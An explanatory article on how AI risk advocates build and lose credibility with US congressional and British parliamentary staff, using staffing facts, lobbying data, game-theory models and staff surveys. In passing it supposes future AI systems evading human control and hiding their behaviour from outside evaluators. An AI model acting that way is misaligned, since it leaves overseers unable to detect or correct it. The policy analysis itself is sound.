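# How AI risk advocates earn, keep and lose credibility with legislators and their staff

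## How legislators get information, and who warns them about AI

AI risk advocates are groups and experts who urge lawmakers to act against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as AI that helps people build biological weapons or AI systems that humans can no longer control. Few legislators have technical training, and most of their aides cover many subjects at once. Both therefore act largely on what other people tell them, so their decisions depend heavily on whom they believe.

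Credibility here means that a legislator or staffer is ready to act on what a source says without checking all of it. Many people who lobby think it takes years to earn. Most of the evidence about credibility comes from the US Congress, with some from US states and the British Parliament.

### Who handles AI in Congress

Members of Congress vote, sponsor bills and question witnesses, but their aides do most of the reading. Personal office staff work for one legislator. Among them, an AI risk advocate usually most needs to meet a legislative assistant, who follows a portfolio of subjects, meets outside groups on the member's behalf, drafts bills and recommends votes. The Senate Employment Office's *position descriptions*, a guide for job seekers, lists three to five years of related policy experience as the usual minimum for the job. A legislative director supervises the legislative assistants,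 sets priorities and reviews everything they write.

Committee staff work for a committee's majority or minority and specialize in its subjects. A committee counsel or professional staff member picks witnesses, writes the chair's questions, and drafts bills and amendments. The job description also includes dealing with advocacy groups. While a legislative assistant can get a member's name onto a bill, a committee counsel can change its wording or decide who testifies about it.

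*Congressional Staff*, from the Congressional Research Service, which serves members of both parties, describes short career ladders on which aides gain large responsibilities quickly. It also reports as many as 500 separate employing offices in the House and about 135 in the Senate, each with its own job criteria. Because there is no central desk, an advocate has to establish a reputation office by office.

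### The two-year clock

Each numbered Congress lasts two years. A member introduces a bill, and the House or Senate refers it to one or more committees, where most bills die. If the chair takes an interest, the committee may hold hearings and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. The bill then needs a floor vote, passage by the other chamber in identical wording, and the president's signature. If a bill hasn't finished this process when the Congress ends, it lapses, and its sponsors must introduce a new one.

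On October 29, 2026, five House members introduced H.R. 10946, which would give Congress its own office of technology experts. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, noted that about two months remained to pass it and that similar bills had failed in earlier Congresses. The House numbers its bills in sequence, so members had introduced close to 11,000 in under two years. An advocate who wins over an office in the autumn of an election year may have to repeat the work in January, possibly with a different aide.

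### How little attention there is

Nobody has good measurements of how long staff spend on AI, but advocates have made estimates. In 2025 one advocate who lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation did the arithmetic for a hardworking aide. Suppose the aide works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with about 20 topics, and each topic with about 25 live proposals:

3,000 ÷ 6 ÷ 20 ÷ 25 = 1 hour per proposal per year.

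Interruptions cut the hour to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes. Other advocacy writing has since wrongly repeated this figure as the time an average staffer has for AI as a whole. On the same assumptions, that would be 25 hours. The inputs are guesses, and the advocate was arguing for more spending on advocacy. The weakest assumption is the even split of time, since an aide whose boss wants an AI bill will drop other work. Even if the estimate is several times too low, the aide can't check much of what a visitor says about any one proposal.

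The British figures also come from an advocate. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez estimated that a typical member of Parliament (MP) has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. By her estimate, 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot.

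First-hand experience could help legislators check claims about AI, but they have less of it than they might. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not authorized to use the more advanced tools at the center of the safety debate. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, critics told Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) that politicians who do not use AI cannot grasp how rapidly it is changing.

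Some members admit the limits of their knowledge. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the sponsors' statement on H.R. 10946, Rep. Sean Casten said he was confident in his judgment of energy technologies but didn't have the same expertise on cybersecurity or gene drives. Aides get their instructions from such members. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staffers, described the typical request: the boss wants to do something on AI, and the aide has no further direction.

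### The office Congress closed

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees took their expert advice on research programs from the same scientists who had conceived the programs and would spend the money. Congress partly addressed this problem in 1972 by creating the now-defunct Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give it early, unbiased information on what new technologies might do.

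The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how the office was set up. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, plus the office's director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. Only a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study, though a committee chair could also ask for one on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The assessments did not recommend a policy, so a member could accept the facts in one and still vote either way.

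The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports in 23 years, by the usual count, which includes background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. In 1995, amid Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government, Congress cut off the office's funding, then about $21 million a year, but never repealed the law that set it up. Critics had complained for years that its studies arrived too late for the bills they concerned, that some showed bias, and that the office served a narrow circle in Congress. In the final debate, they argued mainly that other bodies could do the same work.

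The office closed even though it had a balanced board, made no recommendations and had many admirers. Legislators can believe a source and still decide not to fund it, and a source that some members trust deeply may matter little to the rest.

The replacements are partial. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019 it set up a dedicated science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, though it had planned for 140. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full substitute. Germany kept its equivalent office, and its parliament had a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch.

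Congress also commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to review congressional science advice. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the review found a "modest gap" in help with finding experts. Offices relied on their own contact lists, and staff wanted a standing roster of people to call. For an outside group, day-to-day credibility consists largely of being on those lists.

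H.R. 10946 addresses some of the old complaints. Its office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicate work. The bill doesn't specify a funding amount.

### Who fills the gap

Companies supply much of the information legislators get about AI. Transformer put federal lobbying spending for 2025 at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI together, though the Meta and Google totals cover far more than AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes lobbyists for AI firms carrying draft bills around Capitol Hill, including one that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. An aide with half an hour and no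 technical training has good reason to start from someone else's draft, but can't easily tell whether thresholds like these are sensible or far too high.

Several kinds of AI risk advocates compete for legislators' limited time. Research institutes publish analysis and brief staff on it. Campaign groups, such as ControlAI in Britain, ask legislators to take a specific public action. Academic witnesses, such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, bring reputations they earned outside politics. Company employees know the systems first-hand but have a stake in the rules, so a warning from someone who has resigned and given up valuable shares can sound different from the same warning from a chief executive. Some funders also pay for fellows to work in congressional offices.

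US tax law limits how much many of these groups may lobby. Most research institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3). Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in return the charities must stay out of election campaigns and keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work. Many charities can instead choose a spending test, which lets them spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million a year. Nonpartisan research does not count as lobbying, nor does testimony that a committee has requested in writing. A "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its cause, but its donors get no deduction, and many foundations cannot or will not fund it. Some advocates run one organization of each type.

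These rules make research easier to fund than lobbying, which may help explain the balance between research and advocacy in the field. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay in favor of more advocacy, reports about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI safety work. It also reports that in 2023 industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society groups did.

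### Being heard, being believed and being obeyed

Advocates can get access, meaning a meeting or a reply, without being believed, so the number of meetings is a poor measure of influence. The Center for AI Policy, a US group that lobbied on catastrophic risk, met congressional offices throughout 2024. That December, the House's bipartisan task force on AI published its findings. In its *Hill Op-Ed* (2025), the center complained that the word "catastrophic" appeared only once in the 273 pages, in a footnote. The meetings alone would not have predicted this. A word count is a crude test, though, and members may have believed the warnings but put other issues first.

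Experts can also have credibility with legislators without having access to them. García Martínez, who briefed legislators for ControlAI, wrote that as a campaigner she lacked the standing to make the case for extinction risk on her own, so she opened with a 2023 statement that called that risk a global priority and handed over the list of signatories. Legislators scanned the names and began to take the claim seriously, although signatories such as Hinton and Bengio were not present. This is borrowed credibility, where people believe a messenger because of the experts or institutions the messenger quotes.

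Agreeing with a source means sharing its conclusion, which doesn't require trusting it. The Federation of American Scientists and the companies whose drafts are in circulation both want Congress to regulate AI, but the Federation is openly suspicious of those drafts. A legislator can likewise vote for a law that a company wants after having someone else check every line.

Electoral pressure works through voters, whatever the legislator thinks of the messenger. ControlAI carried a YouGov poll into its meetings in which 87 percent of the British public supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. An MP who thinks the danger exaggerated might still act on that number. (ControlAI worked with YouGov on the poll, so the MP does have to believe the number.)

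The four are hard to tell apart during a meeting. García Martínez observed that parliamentarians are polite and will not tell a visitor that the briefing wasted their time, so she looked for actions, such as introducing her to a colleague or offering to host an event. One in three of the lawmakers she met publicly backed the campaign's statement on extinction risk. That is good evidence that they agree with the statement, but it is less clear how far they would rely on ControlAI's word about something else.

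### Slow to build, quick to lose, not for sale

People who lobby commonly believe that credibility builds slowly, is lost quickly and cannot be bought. It builds through checkable claims, which are statements the listener can find true or false soon enough to judge the speaker by them. "The committee will vote on Thursday" is checkable in this sense, while "Advanced AI could escape human control" is not, or at least not yet. If an aide gives a group half an hour a year, the group accumulates checkable claims slowly, so its reputation also builds slowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) similarly argues that if a revived technology office does its job well, members will bring it their questions early and keep coming back.

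It seems plausible that advocates can lose credibility quickly. An aide who passes on an advocate's false statement embarrasses the legislator, and can easily avoid a repeat by calling someone else.

The claim that money cannot buy credibility is the most doubtful of the three. Companies hire former aides as lobbyists, part of the "revolving door" between government jobs and lobbying, and presumably pay them partly for the trust they have earned among legislators and staff. Turnover among members and staff complicates the other two claims. When an aide leaves, a group loses whatever trust it had built with that aide, but the aide's successor may not know about the group's past mistakes.

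## Models of when to believe an interested source

A legislative aide has to decide whether to believe a visitor who knows more than she does about a subject, wants something from her, and makes a claim she can't easily check. Economists and political scientists have studied the general form of this problem since the early 1980s. They reduce the meeting to a few assumptions and work out what a sensible listener would believe. No office works exactly like this, but the models help show when credibility should be slow to earn and when a newcomer could be believed right away.

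### When talk costs nothing

In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), one person knows a fact that another needs when choosing an action that affects them both. Before the listener chooses, the first person sends a message, which is free to send whether it is true or false. The sender can't prove it, and the listener can't punish a lie. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

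Crawford and Sobel showed that a sender whose interests differ from the listener's won't reveal the exact fact. In effect, the sender reports only which of several ranges it falls in. They also showed that messages carry more information as the two sets of interests come closer. (In a corrigendum, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in the proof that such patterns exist, but that theorem stands.)

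The standard textbook version, in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, gives the sender a fixed bias. For example, suppose the danger from an AI system is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. A staffer wants the strength of regulation to match the danger, while an advocate wants it to be 0.1 higher. The staffer can't take the advocate's numbers at face value, because the advocate would then add 0.1 to each of them.

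The advocate can still credibly send one of two messages. "Low" means a danger between 0 and 0.3, and the staffer responds with the midpoint, 0.15. "High" means a danger between 0.3 and 1, and she responds with 0.65. At a danger of exactly 0.3, the advocate would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below that point the advocate prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so the advocate has no reason to lie. With a bias of 0.01, the advocate can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the staffer learns nothing.

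The "high" range covers 70 percent of the scale, so an advocate who is known to want more regulation can't easily convey to a staffer whether a danger is serious or extreme. An advocate can be biased in this sense without being dishonest, for example by giving more weight to future generations than the staffer does.

### Building a reputation and spending it

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender and listener meet once. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), they meet repeatedly, and the listener doesn't know whether the sender is a friend who shares her interests or an enemy who wants the opposite. She can judge only by the sender's behavior, so a sender becomes credible by being consistently accurate about things that matter to the listener.

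An enemy can also report truthfully for a while and then use the trust it has earned to pass off a falsehood when it matters. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarize the usual pattern in these models as trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust from then on.

A sender who lies gains on today's decision but loses influence over later ones, so lying becomes more attractive when today's decision is unusually large or few later decisions remain. When the largest vote arrives, a clean record on small matters is weaker evidence than it looks, because an enemy would have built the same record. An advocate who thinks that one bill could prevent a catastrophe has an unusually strong reason to sacrifice their reputation by lying about it, and so does a company whose main product the bill would restrict.

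People do seem to manage credibility in roughly this way. In a laboratory experiment, *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found that leaders chose not to give advice that might have earned them money, so that their followers would keep believing them.

### Counting correct claims

Most visitors to a congressional office are not enemies in Sobel's sense. A staffer more often has to worry that a group is sloppy. Suppose she has just met one and thinks it equally likely to be careful, in which case 95 percent of its checkable claims are right, or careless, in which case 70 percent are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, has a simple form when she states her belief as odds:

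new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if careful ÷ chance of the result if careless)

She starts at odds of 1 to 1. Each correct claim multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. After five correct claims the odds are 4.6 to 1, so she is 82 percent confident that the group is careful. After ten they are about 21 to 1, or just over 95 percent.

A wrong claim divides the odds by six (0.30/0.05), which cancels the effect of about six correct claims. If the eleventh claim is wrong, her confidence falls from 95 percent to 78 percent.

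A group that makes one checkable claim a quarter needs two and a half years to make ten, which is longer than a Congress lasts. Even a careful group has only a 60 percent chance of getting ten in a row right, so allowing for errors it needs about 15 claims on average, or nearly four years. In this example, credibility takes longer to build than to lose, as lobbyists say it does.

But the answer depends heavily on the inputs. The table keeps the careful group at 95 percent and the starting odds at 1 to 1, and varies the figure for the careless group.

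| Careless group's accuracy | Correct claims in a row for 95% confidence | One error divides the odds by | Time at one claim a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 months |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 2.5 years |
| 85% | 27 | 3 | 6.75 years |

How often a group makes checkable claims matters just as much. A group that works with an aide every week during a markup might make ten in ten weeks, about who will offer which amendment or what a clause would do. The claims have to be ones a careless group would sometimes get wrong. Anyone can read a hearing date off a committee's website, so getting one right is weak evidence that a group is careful.

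She may also not need 95 percent confidence. Before the group has a track record, the chance that its next claim is right is already 82.5 percent, halfway between 95 and 70. After ten correct claims it is 94 percent. If a mistake would hurt her nine times as much as a correct claim would help her, she should act once the chance passes 90 percent, which takes five correct claims. For a question at a hearing, where an error does little harm, she might reasonably rely on a group she met last week. The years of waiting apply to requests that could embarrass her boss.

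The calculation treats each claim as independent evidence and the group's quality as fixed. Ten claims from one well-placed friend on a committee may be only one piece of evidence about the group.

### Warnings that nobody can check soon

A staffer can check claims about votes and clauses within weeks, but not the warnings that matter most to AI risk advocates. Suppose one group puts the chance of some severe harm during the next two years at 10 percent, and another puts it at 1 percent. The first group therefore gives a 90 percent chance that the harm won't happen, and the second gives 99 percent. If two years pass without it, the odds that the first group is right rather than the second are multiplied by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. A staffer who had thought the two equally likely to be right would now give the more worried group 48 percent, so she has learned almost nothing about which to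 believe.

If both groups repeat their forecasts every two years and the harm never comes, she needs 31 periods, or 62 years, to become 95 percent confident that the less worried group was right. If the harm does occur, the odds immediately shift tenfold toward the more worried group, but by then the warning has failed to prevent it. A law can make the evidence even harder to interpret. When Congress acts on a warning and no harm follows, both those who thought the law necessary and those who thought it pointless can say they expected this.

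Years without the predicted harm should therefore discredit a group that said it was nearly certain by a fixed date, but not a group that gave it a 10 percent chance. Legislators may not make this distinction. Judging how past warnings about AI have held up requires checking them against what happened.

A staffer who cannot yet check a group's long-term forecasts can use its near-term claims to judge how reliable the group is. If care, honesty and technical understanding improve both, then accurate near-term claims are evidence that the long-term forecasts are good too. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely accuracy in the two is correlated.

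Suppose a legislative staffer thinks a careful group has a 90 percent chance of being sound on distant risks and a careless one has a 10 percent chance. If a group's record of correctly predicting votes raises her confidence that it is careful from 50 to 95 percent, her confidence in its long-range judgment rises from 50 to 86 percent. If the two chances are 60 and 40 percent instead, the same record raises her confidence in its long-range judgment only to 59 percent. If near-term accuracy is unrelated to long-range judgment, that confidence stays at 50 percent however many votes the group predicts correctly.

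A group's accuracy in counting votes is probably only loosely linked to its accuracy about AI. Counting votes takes contacts and forecasting what AI systems will do in ten years takes a theory of how they develop, so a person can be good at one and bad at the other. A group that knows today's models well may still be wrong about models built differently. Vote counters also find out within days when they are wrong and can improve, which long-range forecasters mostly can't do. If a group's judgment is skewed anywhere, it is probably skewed on the question that brought it to Washington, and an accurate record on procedure won't reveal that.

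Advocates can make their testable claims more relevant to their warning by choosing claims that follow from the same reasoning. A group that expects future systems to evade human control could predict, before the next generation of models appears, what outside evaluators will find when they test whether those models hide their behavior. A failed prediction should count against the theory as well as the group, but a successful one supports the theory only to the extent that people who reject the warning predicted something different. Predicting only that the next models will be more capable proves little, since nearly everyone in the debate expects it.

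### When a true warning costs the adviser

In the models so far, a correct claim always helps the group that made it. This changes when the staffer worries that the group has a fixed agenda. *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001) models an adviser who sees an imperfect signal about which of two situations holds. A "good" adviser wants exactly what the decision maker wants, while a "bad" one wants the decision pushed in the same direction whatever the facts. The decision maker hears the advice, acts, learns the truth, and revises her opinion of the adviser before they meet again.

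Apply this to a group that may be either honest or alarmist, with the staffer starting at even odds. Let an honest group read the situation correctly three times in four, a figure Morris uses in his own examples, and let an alarmist group warn every time. Assume too that honest groups report what they see. His formulas then give these results:

- The group warns, and the danger is real: her belief that the group is honest falls from 50 to 43 percent.
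- The group warns, and the danger is not real: it falls to 20 percent.
- The group says there is no danger: it rises to 100 percent, whatever happens.

A correct warning lowers the group's credibility here because an alarmist group warns every time the danger is real, while an honest one sometimes misses it. Each warning therefore gives a staffer slightly more reason to suspect the group is alarmist. In the earlier example, a correct claim raised trust because the worry was that the group was careless, and careless groups get more things wrong. A staffer may have both worries about the same organization, and the credit it earns for being right depends on which is stronger.

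Honest advisers can foresee this. Morris shows that one who cares enough about being heard later will sometimes suppress a true warning now, with the good motive of keeping useful influence. If later decisions matter enough relative to the present one, the advice carries no information, because the decision maker knows everyone has reason to say the safe thing. This loss is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, and an honest group will still give a warning that is important enough.

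Morris's result doesn't always hold. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) describes circumstances in which unbiased experts take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations. Morris's result also depends on advisers being unable to prove afterwards what they saw. If they can, concern for reputation can enforce honesty. An AI risk group can provide much of this proof with a test that a congressional office can have someone else repeat, but none of it with an expert's overall impression that a system is dangerous.

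The model also suggests that a group should let staff see it decline to raise an alarm, for example by saying that a frightening news story is wrong or that a bill sold as a safety measure would do nothing. A reflexive alarmist would be unlikely to say such things, but a clever one might say them to gain trust, which is the problem Sobel describes.

An earlier draft, Morris (1997), applies similar reasoning to competence. People with poor information are more likely to believe strange things, so a surprising report makes the speaker look less competent. Suppose careful groups call one AI system in fifty dangerous and careless groups call one in ten dangerous. A single warning then divides the odds that a group is careful by five, before anyone knows whether the warning is right. Morris concludes that a scientist does better to build a reputation on conservative findings before revealing radical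 ones. This is sound advice for a group with time to spare, but if the danger is close, following it means withholding the most important thing the group knows.

Morris compares his adviser's situation with one in which a new decision maker takes over and can't see what happened before. An honest adviser then loses the reason to suppress a true warning, but a biased one loses the reason to tell the truth, so turnover can help or hurt overall. A group that loses an aide who trusted it may at least gain some freedom to speak plainly.

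### Checks and rival lobbyists

A staffer can check some claims herself and listen to the other side, so she can catch a false claim before events expose it. David Austen-Smith and John Wright include both possibilities in a model of competitive lobbying. As Rasmusen describes the model, a legislator must decide which of two policies will win reelection, and two opposed lobbyists try to influence the choice.

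Occasional checks can be enough to deter false claims. Suppose a group gains one unit of influence from a false claim that nobody checks, and loses nine units of future influence if it is caught. Lying benefits the group only if the chance of a check is below one in ten. A staffer who is short of time could therefore check one claim in ten, at random, and take the rest on trust. An established group has more credibility to lose, so it is easier to deter than a new one. A sensible staffer therefore checks newcomers more often, even if they are just as honest.

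A staffer can leave some of the checking to rivals, because an AI company and a risk group each have a strong incentive to find errors in the other's briefings. If she shows each side's paper to the other, she can learn a good deal from what neither disputes, unless both sides want her to believe the same false thing.

*Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote* (Sloof 1997) corrects an analysis by Austen-Smith and Wright, which missed some possible outcomes because it assumed that an informed group is also informative. A group may have done excellent research and still be unable to convey it, because the legislator knows it would say the same thing whatever it had found. Their main conclusion survived the correction. Often only one of the two sides lobbies a given legislator, typically the side that starts at a disadvantage, and the favored side lobbies mainly to answer it. But Sloof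 overturned their result that a legislator is more likely to choose correctly when the groups have more at stake, and found that higher stakes can make a correct decision less likely. Both sides of the AI debate consider the stakes enormous, so a staffer shouldn't take intense lobbying as a sign that the truth will come out.

Even when a legislator can't check a claim, a group that spends heavily or a person who resigns a well-paid job to make it shows conviction in a way that words alone can't, though they may still be wrong. Rasmusen finds that such displays help most on obscure issues and when politicians are wrongly confident that they know what voters think. On an important issue where the politician is undecided, the option of making them can leave both the lobbying group and the electorate worse off. AI has moved from being an obscure issue toward being an important one on which politicians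 are undecided.

### Helping allies

All these models treat lobbying as an attempt to change someone's mind. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) noticed that lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the goal is persuasion. Austen-Smith and Wright explained some of this by arguing that groups lobby their allies to counter the other side. If so, groups should concentrate on wavering allies and leave the firmest ones alone, but Hall and Deardorff found that this didn't fit the evidence.

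Their own model starts from assumptions that most people who have worked in Congress would accept. Influencing policy takes effort, offices have limited time and staff, and legislators care about several issues, some more than others. Lobbyists specialize, so they can supply research, drafting and political intelligence to an office that already shares their group's goals but lacks the time to pursue them. This help lets the office do more toward the legislator's goals without changing them.

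Hall and Deardorff compare lobbying to a matching grant. If a group hands an aide a finished speech that saves her five hours, she may spend most of those hours on another issue, such as farm policy. If the group offers to work through an amendment with her, she gets the help only if she puts in time too, so she shifts effort toward the group's issue and leaves some lower-priority work undone.

Several predictions follow. Groups should lobby their strongest allies most, favor allies with the power to get things done, such as committee leaders, and seldom lobby undecided legislators. Legislators should also seek out friendly groups. A public interest group that can't fund campaigns or mobilize voters should still gain access, because it can offer work and expertise.

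This weakens the case that credibility must take years. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, an ally's bias is close to zero, so the staffer has little reason to worry about its motives. She still has to worry about its competence, because a friendly group's mistake embarrasses her boss as badly as a hostile group's lie. The counting example still applies to accuracy, but a group that drafts alongside her gives her work to check every week.

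Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to persuade legislators directly when the legislator's preference is weak, a public vote will probably decide the matter, and the outcome is in doubt, a combination they consider uncommon. Later research has found a larger role for persuasion. *How Lobbying Matters*, a review in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, reports that lobbyists change policymakers' positions by giving them information.

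The ally model also fits new issues less well than old ones. A group can only subsidize legislators who already share its goals, and at first few legislators were concerned about catastrophic risk from AI. The British lawmakers who backed ControlAI's statement after a briefing look more like uncommitted legislators whom the group persuaded. But signing a statement takes almost no effort, and Hall and Deardorff's theory is about who does the legislative work afterwards.

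### Faster signals than a track record

In practice, staffers rarely keep a tally of claims. Hall and Deardorff point out that an undecided legislator gets guidance from committee reports, party whips, colleagues and the White House before hearing from any lobbyist. Relying on these shortcuts can be sensible even by the models' standards.

If an experienced aide in another office would vouch for 80 percent of careful groups and 20 percent of careless ones, her recommendation multiplies the odds that a group is careful by four. Four or five correct claims would have the same effect, but a group that makes one claim a quarter would need more than a year to make that many. The aide can give her recommendation in a phone call. A second recommendation adds much less evidence if the second aide is only repeating the first.

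Party is a rough guide to a source's bias. If messages from people with similar goals carry more information, a staffer may have good reason to listen mainly to her own side. However, whatever makes an advocacy group look friendly to one party may make it look biased to the other. Credentials are better evidence of competence than of agenda, since a distinguished expert can still be an alarmist or have a financial interest.

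Listeners probably also correct for bias less than the models assume. Chung and Harbaugh tested expert advice in the laboratory and found that experts pandered to what decision makers already favored, and that decision makers only partly discounted the advice. Disclosing the experts' incentives could help but would not guarantee unbiased advice. But most subjects were somewhat reluctant to lie, so cheap talk may be more honest than theory predicts.

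Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections*, model how an interest group can persuade a legislature through one of its members. The group has technical information about the quality of a reform. It can publish this information once someone has proposed the reform, or show it privately to a single legislator, who may then endorse the reform. For the private route to work, the legislator must be close enough to the group to be persuadable and close enough to the middle of the chamber to persuade others. A connection becomes more valuable as the legislator's views get closer to the group's, but past a certain point its value drops to zero, because legislators in the middle learn nothing from the endorsement of someone so closely aligned with the group. The person who controls the agenda is an exception and can be worth reaching despite large disagreements,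 since a chair who distrusts everyone else's endorsements can be persuaded only by seeing the evidence firsthand.

The legislator who is quickest to win over may therefore be the wrong ally. Awad and Minaudier also find that when policies are more complex and a group's information is less reliable, fewer legislators are worth persuading in this way, but each of them is worth more. AI policy seems to fit this description, so a newcomer might gain more from one respected member near the center of a committee than from a dozen enthusiastic members at its edge.

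## What legislators and staff say they trust

Models can only show whom a sensible staffer would believe. Several organizations have asked real staffers whom they believe, but most don't answer. Those who do have reason to describe themselves as careful judges of evidence, so their answers need to be checked against what they do.

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, invited about 2,723 senior staffers to take a survey in late 2023, and 138 (5 percent) did. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that more than half of the respondents had worked in Congress for over ten years. The foundation had mostly invited chiefs of staff, legislative directors, communications directors and committee staff directors. The results are therefore a poor guide to the views of legislative assistants, whom an advocate usually meets first.

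The report describes the conditions in which staff choose outside sources, but does not rank those sources. Of the staff who gave an opinion, 81 percent felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. The share who were very satisfied with their access to nonpartisan expertise inside the legislative branch rose by 20 percentage points in a year, though some of that rise could be chance because there were so few respondents. One Senate legislative director wrote that overloaded staff "seek out compromised assistance from private sector entities with conflicted interests", which means relying on sources they don't trust.

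### Confident and wrong about voters

Staff tell researchers that constituents influence their advice most. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016 and received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. More than 80 percent of respondents called constituents' opinions or communications extremely or very important.

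The researchers then asked each staffer to guess what share of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies, and compared the guesses with estimates from large public polls. Ninety-one percent of staffers underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Staffers who had worked in Congress longer guessed no better than newer ones. Staffers' own opinions also influenced their guesses, with errors differing by 17 to 36 percentage points, depending on the policy, between those who favored it and those who opposed it.

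Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other liberal membership groups tended to make larger errors in judging voters' views. This doesn't prove that the groups misled them, since something else could lead an office both to hear more from business and to misjudge voters. But in an experiment within the survey, staffers treated letters from businesses as more representative of constituents' views than letters from ordinary constituents.

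A track record can give a source a reason to be accurate only if somebody checks it, and an aide may never learn whether a lobbyist was right about what the district wants. A group can be wrong about public opinion for years and keep its reputation. An AI risk group with a sound poll of the district might therefore correct a real mistake about what constituents want, although AI was not among the five policies.

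### Which sources staff rate highly

GW Today's *Credibility on Capitol Hill* (2012) reported a George Washington University survey that asked nearly 3,000 congressional staff and Washington lobbyists what mattered most for getting access to a member of Congress. Among staff, 45 percent chose credible and reliable information, 28 percent an existing relationship, 12 percent the visitor's reputation, and 11 percent whether the visitor had worked for a legislator. Only 2 percent chose a powerful name as a lobbyist or a donation from the visitor's political action committee. However, the question was about access rather than trust, and few people will tell university researchers that money affects who gets a meeting.

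The Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019) is more directly about trust. The council, an association for people who work in lobbying and public affairs, surveyed 87 congressional staff and 86 federal employees online with the polling firm Morning Consult. The table lists the survey's figures beside the sources staff named as most valuable in 2012.

| Source | Named among most valuable, 2012 | Trusted, 2019 |
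|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office | – | 90% |
| Congressional Research Service | 55% | 88% |
| Federal agencies | 22% | 86% |
| Trade associations | – | 80% |
| Think tanks | – | 79% |
| Lobbyists | – | 61% |
| Academic or issue experts | 39% | – |
| Congressional Budget Office | 32% | – |
| Other congressional staff | 28% | – |

Much of the difference between the columns arises because the surveys asked different questions. Most respondents in 2019 said they trusted federal agencies, but few staffers in 2012 counted them among their most valuable sources. Staff can trust a group in this mild sense and still never call it. The 2019 sample is also small. It included 87 congressional staff, who weren't a random sample, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

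Official nonpartisan bodies rank highest in both surveys. Some evidence from legislators' behavior supports this. *Limits of Lobbying* describes experiments in state legislatures in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a citizen advocate or professional lobbyists did. But trade associations also do well, even though everyone knows whom they work for, so staff apparently don't require a source to be neutral. An open, predictable interest may even help, because an aide can adjust for it.

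### What makes a source worth calling back

Accuracy leads the 2012 list, which is unsurprising because "credible and reliable information" is such an appealing answer. Questions about what staff want but don't get are more informative. *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, 2017) draws together years of surveys by the Congressional Management Foundation. In a 2015 survey of about 200 people, 91 percent found it helpful when a constituent's message explained how a bill would affect the district or state, but only 9 percent saw this frequently. A House legislative assistant told the foundation, "My boss rarely acts if there isn't an impact on his district."

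AI risk advocates have trouble tying their concern to one district, because the catastrophe they warn about would affect everyone. They can still give an aide something to tell the legislator by bringing a researcher from the local university or a poll of the state's voters, though neither makes the danger itself local.

Staff also want to know who else cares about an issue. In a 2014 survey of about 77 legislative directors and legislative assistants, at least 60 percent said it was very helpful for a group to tell them, before a meeting, which local groups an issue affected and which prominent constituents were interested in it. They valued a specific request for action at least as much. If an advocate can't name a bill's supporters, the aide has to find them, and an aide with only half an hour may not do it.

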